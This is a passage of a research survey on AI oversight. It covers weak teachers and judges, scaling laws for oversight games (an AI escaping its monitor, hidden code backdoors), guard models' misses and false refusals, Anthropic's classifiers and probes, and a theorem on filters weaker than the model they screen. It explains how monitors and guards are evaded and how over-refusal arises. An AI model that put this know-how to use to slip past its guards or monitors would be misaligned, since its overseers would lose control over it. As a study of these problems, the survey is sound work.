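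In the simplest case, the student gives neighbouring examples the same answer, and the teacher mislabels a share α of the examples in a category. Suppose a group of examples makes up a share u of those mistakes, and its correctly labelled neighbours make up more than c · u of the examples the teacher labels correctly. If the student copies the mistakes in the group, it also gets those neighbours wrong, so it disagrees with the teacher on more than (1 − α) · c · u of all the examples in the category. If it corrects the mistakes, it disagrees on α · u. Correcting them therefore fits the teacher's labels better if c is at least α/(1 − α), which is 0.25 for a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time.

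Lang and colleagues prove bounds for the more realistic case in which the student is consistent only on average. They also show how to check the condition with limited data, and find evidence for it in a few experiments. However, because the group must have a minimum size, a rare kind of mistake can survive.

They illustrate the student's role with a teacher that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can learn only these two rules. A student that starts from a model of sentence meaning improves on them. It might recognise, for instance, that a review praising an evening despite the horrible weather is positive. It can also label texts that contain neither word.

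### When the teacher sets the limit again

Neither theory guarantees a gain when the teacher's mistakes are systematic and easy to learn. If a teacher gets every paraphrase of a question wrong, the mislabelled examples have no correctly labelled ones near them, and nothing in the labels leads the student to a different answer.

People's mistakes may be of this kind. Suppose a reviewer judges 90% of tasks correctly. A model that always does the right thing gets approval 90% of the time, while a model that does whatever the reviewer thinks is right gets approval every time. Training on the reviewer's labels favours the second model, and so would tests marked by the same reviewer.

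Burns and colleagues worried about a version of this problem in which a very capable model learns to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer. Their experiment may understate the danger, because a large model has read a great deal of human writing and probably knows how people judge things, but may have had little practice at imitating GPT-2's errors. Their student models had also seen human-level work on similar tasks before the experiment, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. A future model's superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out this way.

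A student can also learn misleading patterns from its teacher's labels. Cows often appear on grass in photographs, so a teacher might learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) separates the student's error into what comes from random noise in the labels and what comes from such patterns. In the paper's theoretical model, the student inherits less of the teacher's error when the two represent these patterns less similarly. This is a reason not to choose a teacher from the student's own model family.

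Even a good teacher can fail on unfamiliar examples. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that students often did worse than their teachers when the data changed. Their method uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. It gave more weight to the more accurate teachers without information about which they were, and beat the alternatives by over 30% on the changed data.

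More weak labels don't necessarily help. Under the assumptions of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on such labels doesn't approach the correct answers even with unlimited data. In one experiment in the paper, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that the main limits are the teacher and the training objective, and recommends not training the student for too long.

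### Judging a stronger model

A weak teacher that labels examples on its own doesn't use the stronger model's abilities. A weak judge can use them by questioning the stronger model, examining its work, or reading a debate between two strong models, but the stronger model may then try to mislead the judge.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to evade it. Both have Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability:

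p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

A model's rating in a game depends on its general capability, which Engels and colleagues measure using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Below some level of capability, a model can't play at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises linearly with general capability until it plays as well as possible, and then the rating stops rising. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is more capable in general.

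Engels and colleagues found this pattern in a simple counting game in which the models wrote programs to play against each other. They then tried four games meant to resemble real oversight.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds and the overseer picks one, like a person who has to settle a question by relying on experts. In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them, so the overseers have to detect deception in conversation. In Backdoor Code, which resembles a security review, the opponent hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer has to flag it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates events and decides who has won.

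The slopes of the lines show which model's general capability affects the result more. If the overseer's slope is 0.5, for example, an overseer with 100 more points of general capability gets 50 more points in the game.

| Game | Effect of a more capable overseer | Effect of a more capable opponent | Nested oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer wins more | Almost none | 51.7% |
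| Mafia | Overseer wins more | Opponent wins more, but with a flatter slope | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseer wins slightly more | Opponent wins much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer wins more | Almost none | 9.4% |

In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents were better at writing a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The steep line for opponents is therefore less alarming than it looks.

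### Nested oversight

The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a chain of overseers succeeds. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model that checks the next, until the chain reaches a model 400 points above the first trusted model. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that maximizes this product.

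Splitting a capability gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the two sides are evenly matched when equally capable. Splitting a 400-point gap into two steps then lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6% (0.24 × 0.24). But if the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage, the chance is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. A chain of steps can therefore add to an advantage that overseers already have, but it can't make up for a game that favours the opponent.

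The four percentages aren't directly comparable. A judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. All four percentages also come from extending the fitted lines, since nobody has run these chains, and the calculation assumes that no model reaches the upper plateau. The 10.0% for Backdoor Code looks odd because, in the games actually played, even the strongest opponents hardly exceeded 50% against the weakest overseers. That figure probably depends on extending the opponents' steep line well past the models tested.

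The games are also much simpler than what they represent. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. In Wargames, a model only has to describe an escape, and the narrator reused the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of the transcripts. In real oversight, a failure at one step could make failure at the next more likely, because the compromised model would then be the overseer. The slopes are more informative than the percentages because they show how much a developer could gain by improving the overseer in each kind of task.

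### Weak judges of debates

In Debate, only the judge's capability seemed to matter. An earlier Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), is more detailed and less encouraging. In it, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before judges that were mostly weaker models, using nine sets of questions with two possible answers each. In a debate, two copies argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

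Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, which is a stronger baseline, debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, although giving the judge the article helped more. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate gave the weaker judges little or no benefit, and the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better without it.

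Kenton and colleagues also looked at consultants who argued for the answer they believed, which was right for 84% of the questions without an article. Judges found the consultants about equally convincing when they were right and when they were wrong. If a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time in both cases, the judge is right 77% of the time (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1). Training on these judgements would reward the consultant's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers, even though 77% accuracy may look like decent oversight.

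When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more mistakes but also rejected more correct answers. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for developers who want to train on the judgements, because a stronger model can learn little from a judge that simply agrees with it. Longer debates didn't help, and stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy only slightly. The study didn't train any models on the judgements, so it doesn't show how well the judges would teach a stronger model.

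*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) questions how much the results of Engels and colleagues show about judging debates. The questions stayed equally difficult as the judges improved, so better judges may just have known more of the answers. Separating judging skill from knowledge of the answers would require harder questions for better judges.

### When the judge already knows the model's answer

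Human judges can also do worse with a model's help than if they had accepted all its answers. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after telling them that a model's answers were mostly but not always right. The participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, while the model alone got 75% right.

Some participants also saw arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. This matches what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges.

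A second study gave people more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Experts judged that only about 40% of the listed points were likely to help.

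Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who confirms those may come to trust the conclusion too. Paying some participants $15 for each correct answer didn't remove the effect.

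In an earlier experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a model could beat both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for longer. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Someone who knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and has a model that gets 75% of the rest right, would score 80% this way without spotting a mistake in the model's reasoning. This strategy no longer beats the model alone once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

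Keeping the model's answer from the judge might reduce the bias, but people who test an AI system often know or can guess what it will claim, for instance that it is safe. There is also little evidence that judges do better without the answer. In the second study, a separate group of ten people researched the questions without AI and got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored lower than 98% of them.

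## Guard models: what they miss and what they wrongly refuse

A guard model has much the same task as the weak judges in the oversight experiments, but it must classify every request while the user waits, and the system acts on the result immediately. It can miss harmful text or block harmless text. With a given guard, developers can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

### Scores, thresholds and rare harm

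Most guards are language models trained to classify text. An input guard reads the request and an output guard reads the answer. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes a guard as a score t and a threshold τ. The system blocks a text if t is at least τ and otherwise lets it pass. Developers can change τ without retraining the guard.

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with the centre of the harmful curve three standard deviations higher. Moving the threshold then gives these results:

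| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 10% | 4% |

This guard would score a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time, so it would do extremely well on a test of ranking. But when it is set to block only 0.1% of harmless requests, it misses more than half of the harmful ones. A better guard, with the centres of the harmful and harmless scores four standard deviations apart, would miss 18% at that setting.

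Developers need very low false-refusal rates because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a guard that blocks 0.1% of harmless requests will block about ten of the other 9,999. Even if it also blocks the harmful one, only about one in 11 blocked requests is harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false-refusal rate would have to fall to 0.01%.

Whether ten false refusals for each harmful request blocked are too many depends on how much harm a miss does. If a request is harmful with probability p, blocking it is worthwhile when p times the harm from a miss is greater than (1 − p) times the harm from a false refusal. When p is one in 11, a miss has to be more than ten times as harmful as a false refusal to justify blocking. That is surely true of instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not of a rude joke.

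### Size and accuracy

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) compares Astroware AI's guards with other open guards, whose weights anyone can download. It uses seven sets of labelled prompts: OpenAI's Moderation set, Aegis and Aegis 2.0 (Ghosh and colleagues at Nvidia), ToxicChat (Lin and colleagues, from real conversations with a chatbot), SimpleSafetyTests (Vidgen and colleagues), HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues), and WildGuardTest (Han and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI).

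The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

| Guard | Weights (billions) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 86.2 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard | 4 | 92.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 85.8 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 82.9 |
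| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 70.0 |

The largest of Alibaba's three Qwen3Guard models is 13 times the size of the smallest and scored 1.5 points higher. Google's ShieldGemma, the largest guard in the table, scored lowest. HaloGuard's lead may come from its training data, which pairs each kind of harmful prompt with harmless ones that use similar words. But Astroware ran the comparison itself, and it reports the larger HaloGuard's false-refusal rate as 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another.

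*RealGuard* (2026) has similar results for guards that judge answers instead of prompts. Its tests use answers from HarmBench, WildGuardTest, XSTest (Röttger and colleagues), and BeaverTails and SafeRLHF (both from a group at Peking University). Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and developers choose whether to treat that label as harmful. Treating it as harmful raised the largest model's average F1 from 79.1 to 81.3. The smallest model scored 79.2 with the same setting, so this choice mattered about as much as the 13-fold difference in size.

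A high F1 doesn't make a guard suitable for ordinary traffic, because harmful prompts are more common in these tests than in ordinary use. The smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless test prompts. At that rate, it would block 430 harmless requests for every harmful one in the base-rate example. The number would probably be lower in practice, since test sets contain many borderline prompts.

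Young (2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and larger guards seemed worse.

| Guard | Accuracy | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 59.9 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 48.4 | 97.3 | 21.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 62.4 | 94.3 | 44.9 |
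| ShieldGemma, 9B | 54.7 | 95.9 | 32.2 |

Young suggests that the larger models may have memorised more of their training data. For Llama Guard, the blocking threshold is a simpler explanation. The 1B model blocked more prompts, both harmful and harmless, which raised its accuracy because about 65% of the test prompts were harmful. If harmful and harmless prompts counted equally, the two Llama Guards would score 61% and 60%. The smaller ShieldGemma would still lead by about six points.

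Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about what counts as harmful. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its guard's errors against its own rules. It concluded that the test's label was wrong in 77% of the cases where the guard had supposedly missed harm. For example, the test had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Astroware had an interest in this conclusion, but it accepted that 97% of the false refusals were real mistakes.

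### Unfamiliar prompts

Young's results also show how much a guard's score can depend on familiar test material. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public sources: Chao and colleagues' JailbreakBench, two collections of attack prompts (one from the research group TrustAIRLab and one from a user called jackhhao), and ordinary conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. Young wrote the other 145.

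Qwen3Guard's 8B model got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. One of IBM's Granite guards dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it had done poorly on the public prompts too.

The new prompts were mostly harmful (135 of 145), while the public ones were more mixed, so a guard that tends to allow prompts would lose accuracy for that reason alone. That difference can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because its totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. It may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new ones may simply be harder. Some labels are also open to dispute. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), which a guard could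 reasonably allow.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A detector with 184 million weights had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data, but its F1 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench was zero, meaning it flagged none of the harmful prompts.

A guard can also fail to give a verdict. Two of the guards in Young's test replied to harmful requests as a chatbot would, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Developers usually build guards by training chat models further, and some of the original behaviour evidently remains. A system that uses such a guard needs a rule for what to do when the guard gives no verdict.

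### Harmless requests that look harmful

Guards often react to suspicious words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill" in a question about ending a computer process. XSTest includes many harmless prompts of this kind, and the paper's proposed guard wrongly flagged 4.8% of them.

NotInject, by Hao Li, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, is a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a model. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a Granite guard wrongly flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one such word (1.8%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.6%). ShieldGemma flagged none, but it also missed most of the harmful prompts in Young's test, so it may just flag few prompts of any kind.

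*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a guard blocked it or the target declined, because the difference doesn't matter to users. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues' set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the target alone left 16% unanswered. Adding an 8B guard raised this to 35%. A prompt that encouraged the target to refuse left 86% unanswered, although it stopped none of the attacks in the study. Improving the target's knowledge doesn't help with requests the system refuses, just as a better solver couldn't improve the medical system's estimates when its rules capped them.

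### Uneven treatment of languages

Guard models wrongly refuse prompts in some languages more often than in others. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how one such bias arose. In an early version, the developers translated only harmful prompts into other languages, so the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

The developers then translated harmless prompts too, in roughly equal numbers, but this solved only part of the problem. The table gives the error rates on the company's own multilingual test data.

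| Languages | 0.8B: harmless flagged | 0.8B: harmful missed | 4B: harmless flagged | 4B: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and others | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and others | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

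A fivefold increase in size barely helped the two worst-served groups. The average doesn't show this. On PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages by Kumar and colleagues, the larger HaloGuard had an F1 of 88.0, slightly better than the best rival in the comparison. The test data probably includes many harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, so the guard may flag fewer ordinary questions in Hindi than the table suggests. Even so, the gap between languages is far larger than the gap between guards of different sizes. Putting a stronger target model behind this guard would still leave many Hindi speakers without an answer.

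### Requests that the target would answer

Catching a harmful request adds little if the target would have refused it anyway. With an input guard, the chance that a harmful request gets an answer is:

P(answer reaches user) = P(target would answer) · P(guard passes it | target would answer)

Suppose a target model would answer 10 of 100 harmful requests and refuse the other 90. A guard catches 81 of the 90 but only 4 of the 10. Its recall is 85%, yet 6 harmful requests get answers. If the guard had caught 85% of each group, the expected number of harmful requests answered would be 1.5.

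*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this overlap with Google's Gemma-4-31B as the target, using 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT (Souly et al.). Karne worded each request in three ways with the same aim, and set every guard to flag 1% of ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table covers the wording that Gemma answered most often, in which it answered 340 of the 647 requests. The last three rows are probes, small classifiers that read Gemma's internal activity.

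| Guard or probe | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Combining guards hardly helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. Karne tested them on the 344 requests that Gemma answered in one wording and refused in another. The best single guard let 153 through. All seven together let 184 through when Karne tightened their thresholds to keep the combined false-refusal rate at 1%. Scorers with shared errors cause the same problem in best-of-N.

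Training helped more. Qwen3Guard's recall on the requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89% after the guard was trained on all three wordings of harmful requests and on matching harmless ones, so the guard's size had not been limiting its recall.

### Anthropic's guards for Claude

Open guards try to cover every kind of harm, while Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant only to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the request. Another scores the answer after every token, and the system stops the answer if the score exceeds a threshold.

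With guards based on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system refused more than 95% of attack prompts it hadn't seen in training, compared with 14% for the target alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the guards harder to defeat and reduce the computing power they need. They first changed the guards to judge each answer together with its prompt. "Mix them in equal parts" is harmless advice about paint but may be dangerous advice about chemicals, and a guard that sees only the answer can't distinguish the two. The new exchange guard checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer in context as the target writes it. The existing input guard could already do this without special training, but it was larger than the old output guard, so the guards needed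 50% more computing power.

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put two guards in a cascade. A small guard screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger guard, which makes the decision. The small guard can be allowed many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. It is about a third the size of the larger guard and passes on about 10% of traffic. If a check by the larger guard takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units, and the small guard accounts for 77% of that.

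The final version replaces the small guard with a linear probe. At each token, the target has already computed a vector h of internal activity. The probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · h + b, with P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, this would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion weights.

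Training the probe is harder, because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the token's score, so a token scoring 2 counts about 55 times as much as one scoring −2. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless while adding little to the training loss. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.

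When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The decision depends on both:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_guard

Anthropic offered testers rewards for defeating each design. A serious failure occurs when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

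| Design | Protected model | Serious failures | Testers' queries | Failures per million | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange guard | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and guard | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

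There were too few failures to rank the newer designs. Even the difference between the earlier design's 13 failures in 695,000 queries and the exchange guard's 2 in 226,000 is weak evidence, because chance would favour the exchange guard at least that much about a quarter of the time if the two were equally robust. The three newer designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were only as robust as the earlier design, chance would produce a result at least that favourable about one time in 20. The rewards and questions also changed during testing. No tester in the reward programme defeated the cascade on all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

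Most of the fall in refusals that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes to its new system came before the new architecture. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, and to 0.05% with the new system. The final system refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe. Its clearest advantage is its low computing use, about 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4.

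If one request in 10,000 were a harmful request about weapons, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean five blocked requests in every 10,000, at most one of them harmful. Such requests are probably rarer than that, so nearly all the blocked requests may be harmless.

### What probes borrow from the target

A probe can use knowledge that a small separate guard doesn't have, because it reads the target's activity, which reflects what the target has understood. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, Cunningham and colleagues' probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 guard. Their mistakes were less alike than those of two separate guards, which is why combining the probe with the guard helped. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

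Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that the best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the guard, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margin of error was wide. But probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and the new methods didn't much reduce how often determined attackers succeeded.

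How well a probe detects harmful content depends on the target model it reads. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) applied one method to four models of similar size. The method's average F1 on eight test sets ranged from 84.7 with Qwen3-8B to 89.3 with OLMo2-7B, while the best separate guard model scored 87.8. Replacing the target model can therefore unintentionally make the probe better or worse.

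A probe may also pick up the target's decision instead of an independent judgement of harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this using prompts on which models disagreed. If a probe measures the harm in a prompt, its score shouldn't depend on whether its own model refuses.

Across 15 models, the results depended on where the probe read. Just before the reply began, probes caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. However, the probe scores closely followed whether each model refused. Part of the gain was also an artefact, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which missed some. At the end of the user's prompt, the scores were largely independent of whether the model refused, but less accurate. In every model,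 Latent Guard was worse at ranking harmful prompts from that position than a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

This explains why Karne's probes did so badly on requests that Gemma answered. When Gemma's internal activity showed little sign of harm, Gemma was likely to answer and the probe was likely to miss the request. Anthropic argues that attackers find internal activity much harder to manipulate than final output, but in Gemma a change of wording was enough to shift the probe's reading. Unlike Karne's probes, Anthropic's own probe also reads the answer as the target writes it, which may reveal harm that isn't apparent from the request.

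### Whether the guard decides how safe the pair is

Cunningham and colleagues compared systems that protected different targets. They considered this difference unimportant because, as they read Sharma and colleagues, a system's robustness depends mainly on the robustness of its guard.

The figures for the first Constitutional Classifiers support this for attacks. The attack prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the target alone and 4.4% with the guards. The target therefore stopped 14% of the attacks by itself, and the guards stopped about 95% of the rest. Halving the target's failure rate would have lowered the final rate as much as halving the guards' failure rate, because the final rate is the product of the two. But developers had found it much easier to build a guard that stopped 95% of attacks than to train a target that did.

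The claim is weaker for ordinary harmful requests. Gemma, the target model, refused more than 90% of Karne's 647 requests in their original wording without any guard, so most of them didn't need one.

The target also determines how much damage a miss can do. Even if an attack gets past the guard, a weak model can't explain what it doesn't know. Attacks can also reduce a strong model's abilities. Two that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A guard weaker than its target also faces theoretical limits on what it can catch.

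### Training the target against its guard

Developers can also adapt the target to its guard. The obvious method is to reward the target for answers that the guard passes, but Ball and Haupt argue that this produces answers just below the threshold, where the guard makes the most mistakes. They prove that, under mild assumptions and with a well-chosen threshold, a system is least useful for answers whose score is exactly at the threshold. In their simplest version, the target's reward is the distance from it:

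reward = |t − 0.5|

Clearly safe answers earn a high reward, and so do answers so clearly harmful that the guard will block them.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way with three different guards. GPT-4.1 then rated what reached the user, counting a blocked answer as harmless and unhelpful.

| Guard | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
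| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 2.99 | 2.10 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Granite Guardian (125M) | 3.02 | 2.71 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The scores before training differ because each guard had already blocked some of the untrained model's answers. Harmfulness fell most with the two weaker guards, but mainly because they had let more harm through at the start. Harmfulness still ended higher with them than with Llama Guard, and the target became less helpful. Ball and Haupt suspect that guards this small may not be sophisticated enough to improve a 7B target. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 2B guard reduced helpfulness almost three times as much as the 125M one. The three guards also come from different companies and were trained differently.

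A weak target model can also fail. With Llama Guard as the guard, the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness score on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24.

Rewarding blatant harm is risky because it relies on the guard to catch the result. In another experiment, Ball and Haupt rewarded the target for making its answers to harmful prompts as obviously harmful as possible. The guard missed some of them, and the 7B model's harmfulness score rose from 0.19 to 0.29. They point out that if a guard is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, even the ordinary version of the method could lead the target to produce more of it.

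### Sending requests to a weaker model

A guard can send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. The checks on Anthropic's Fable models can send a request to Opus, so they determine which model's abilities the user gets.

Suppose a guard sends flagged requests to a weaker model that completes 70% of harmless tasks, and the rest to a stronger model that completes 90%. If the guard flags one request in 1,000 from a typical user, that user's success rate is still almost 90%. A toxicologist might have 60% of harmless requests flagged, which gives a success rate of 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70%, or 78%. Improving the stronger model from 90% to 95% would raise the toxicologist's rate only to 80%. Halving the guard's false alarms would raise it to 84%.

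Sending a wrongly flagged request to the weaker model also hurts the user less than refusing it. The success rate falls by 20 percentage points instead of 90, so developers could accept 4.5 times as many false alarms for the same total loss. They could then lower the threshold to catch more harmful requests, but this makes the system safer only if the weaker model refuses those requests or doesn't know enough to help.

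## A theorem on filters weaker than the model they screen

Better training examples greatly improved one guard in Karne's experiment, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some target models, no amount of training will let a small guard catch everything. This is the strongest formal argument that the steerer can limit how safe a pair is.

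The theorem concerns a powerful model that nobody has reason to trust and an outside filter that reads each prompt and either passes it on or rejects it. The filter's developers can send the model test prompts during training, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. The filter must also let nearly all harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could be perfectly safe by rejecting everything.

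The theorem also requires the harmless prompts to be varied. It doesn't apply to a bank that has its customers choose from a menu of 50 questions, because that choice carries only about 5.6 bits, too few to hide a request in.

### Less time than the model

Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

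The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but opening it takes a set number of steps that must be done one after another, so extra processors don't help. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Someone who knows the two primes that multiply to n can skip most of this work. If n has 2,048 binary digits, opening a puzzle might take a billion squarings, while making it takes only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for people who don't know the primes. A quantum computer would provide one, though newer versions of the puzzle may resist it.

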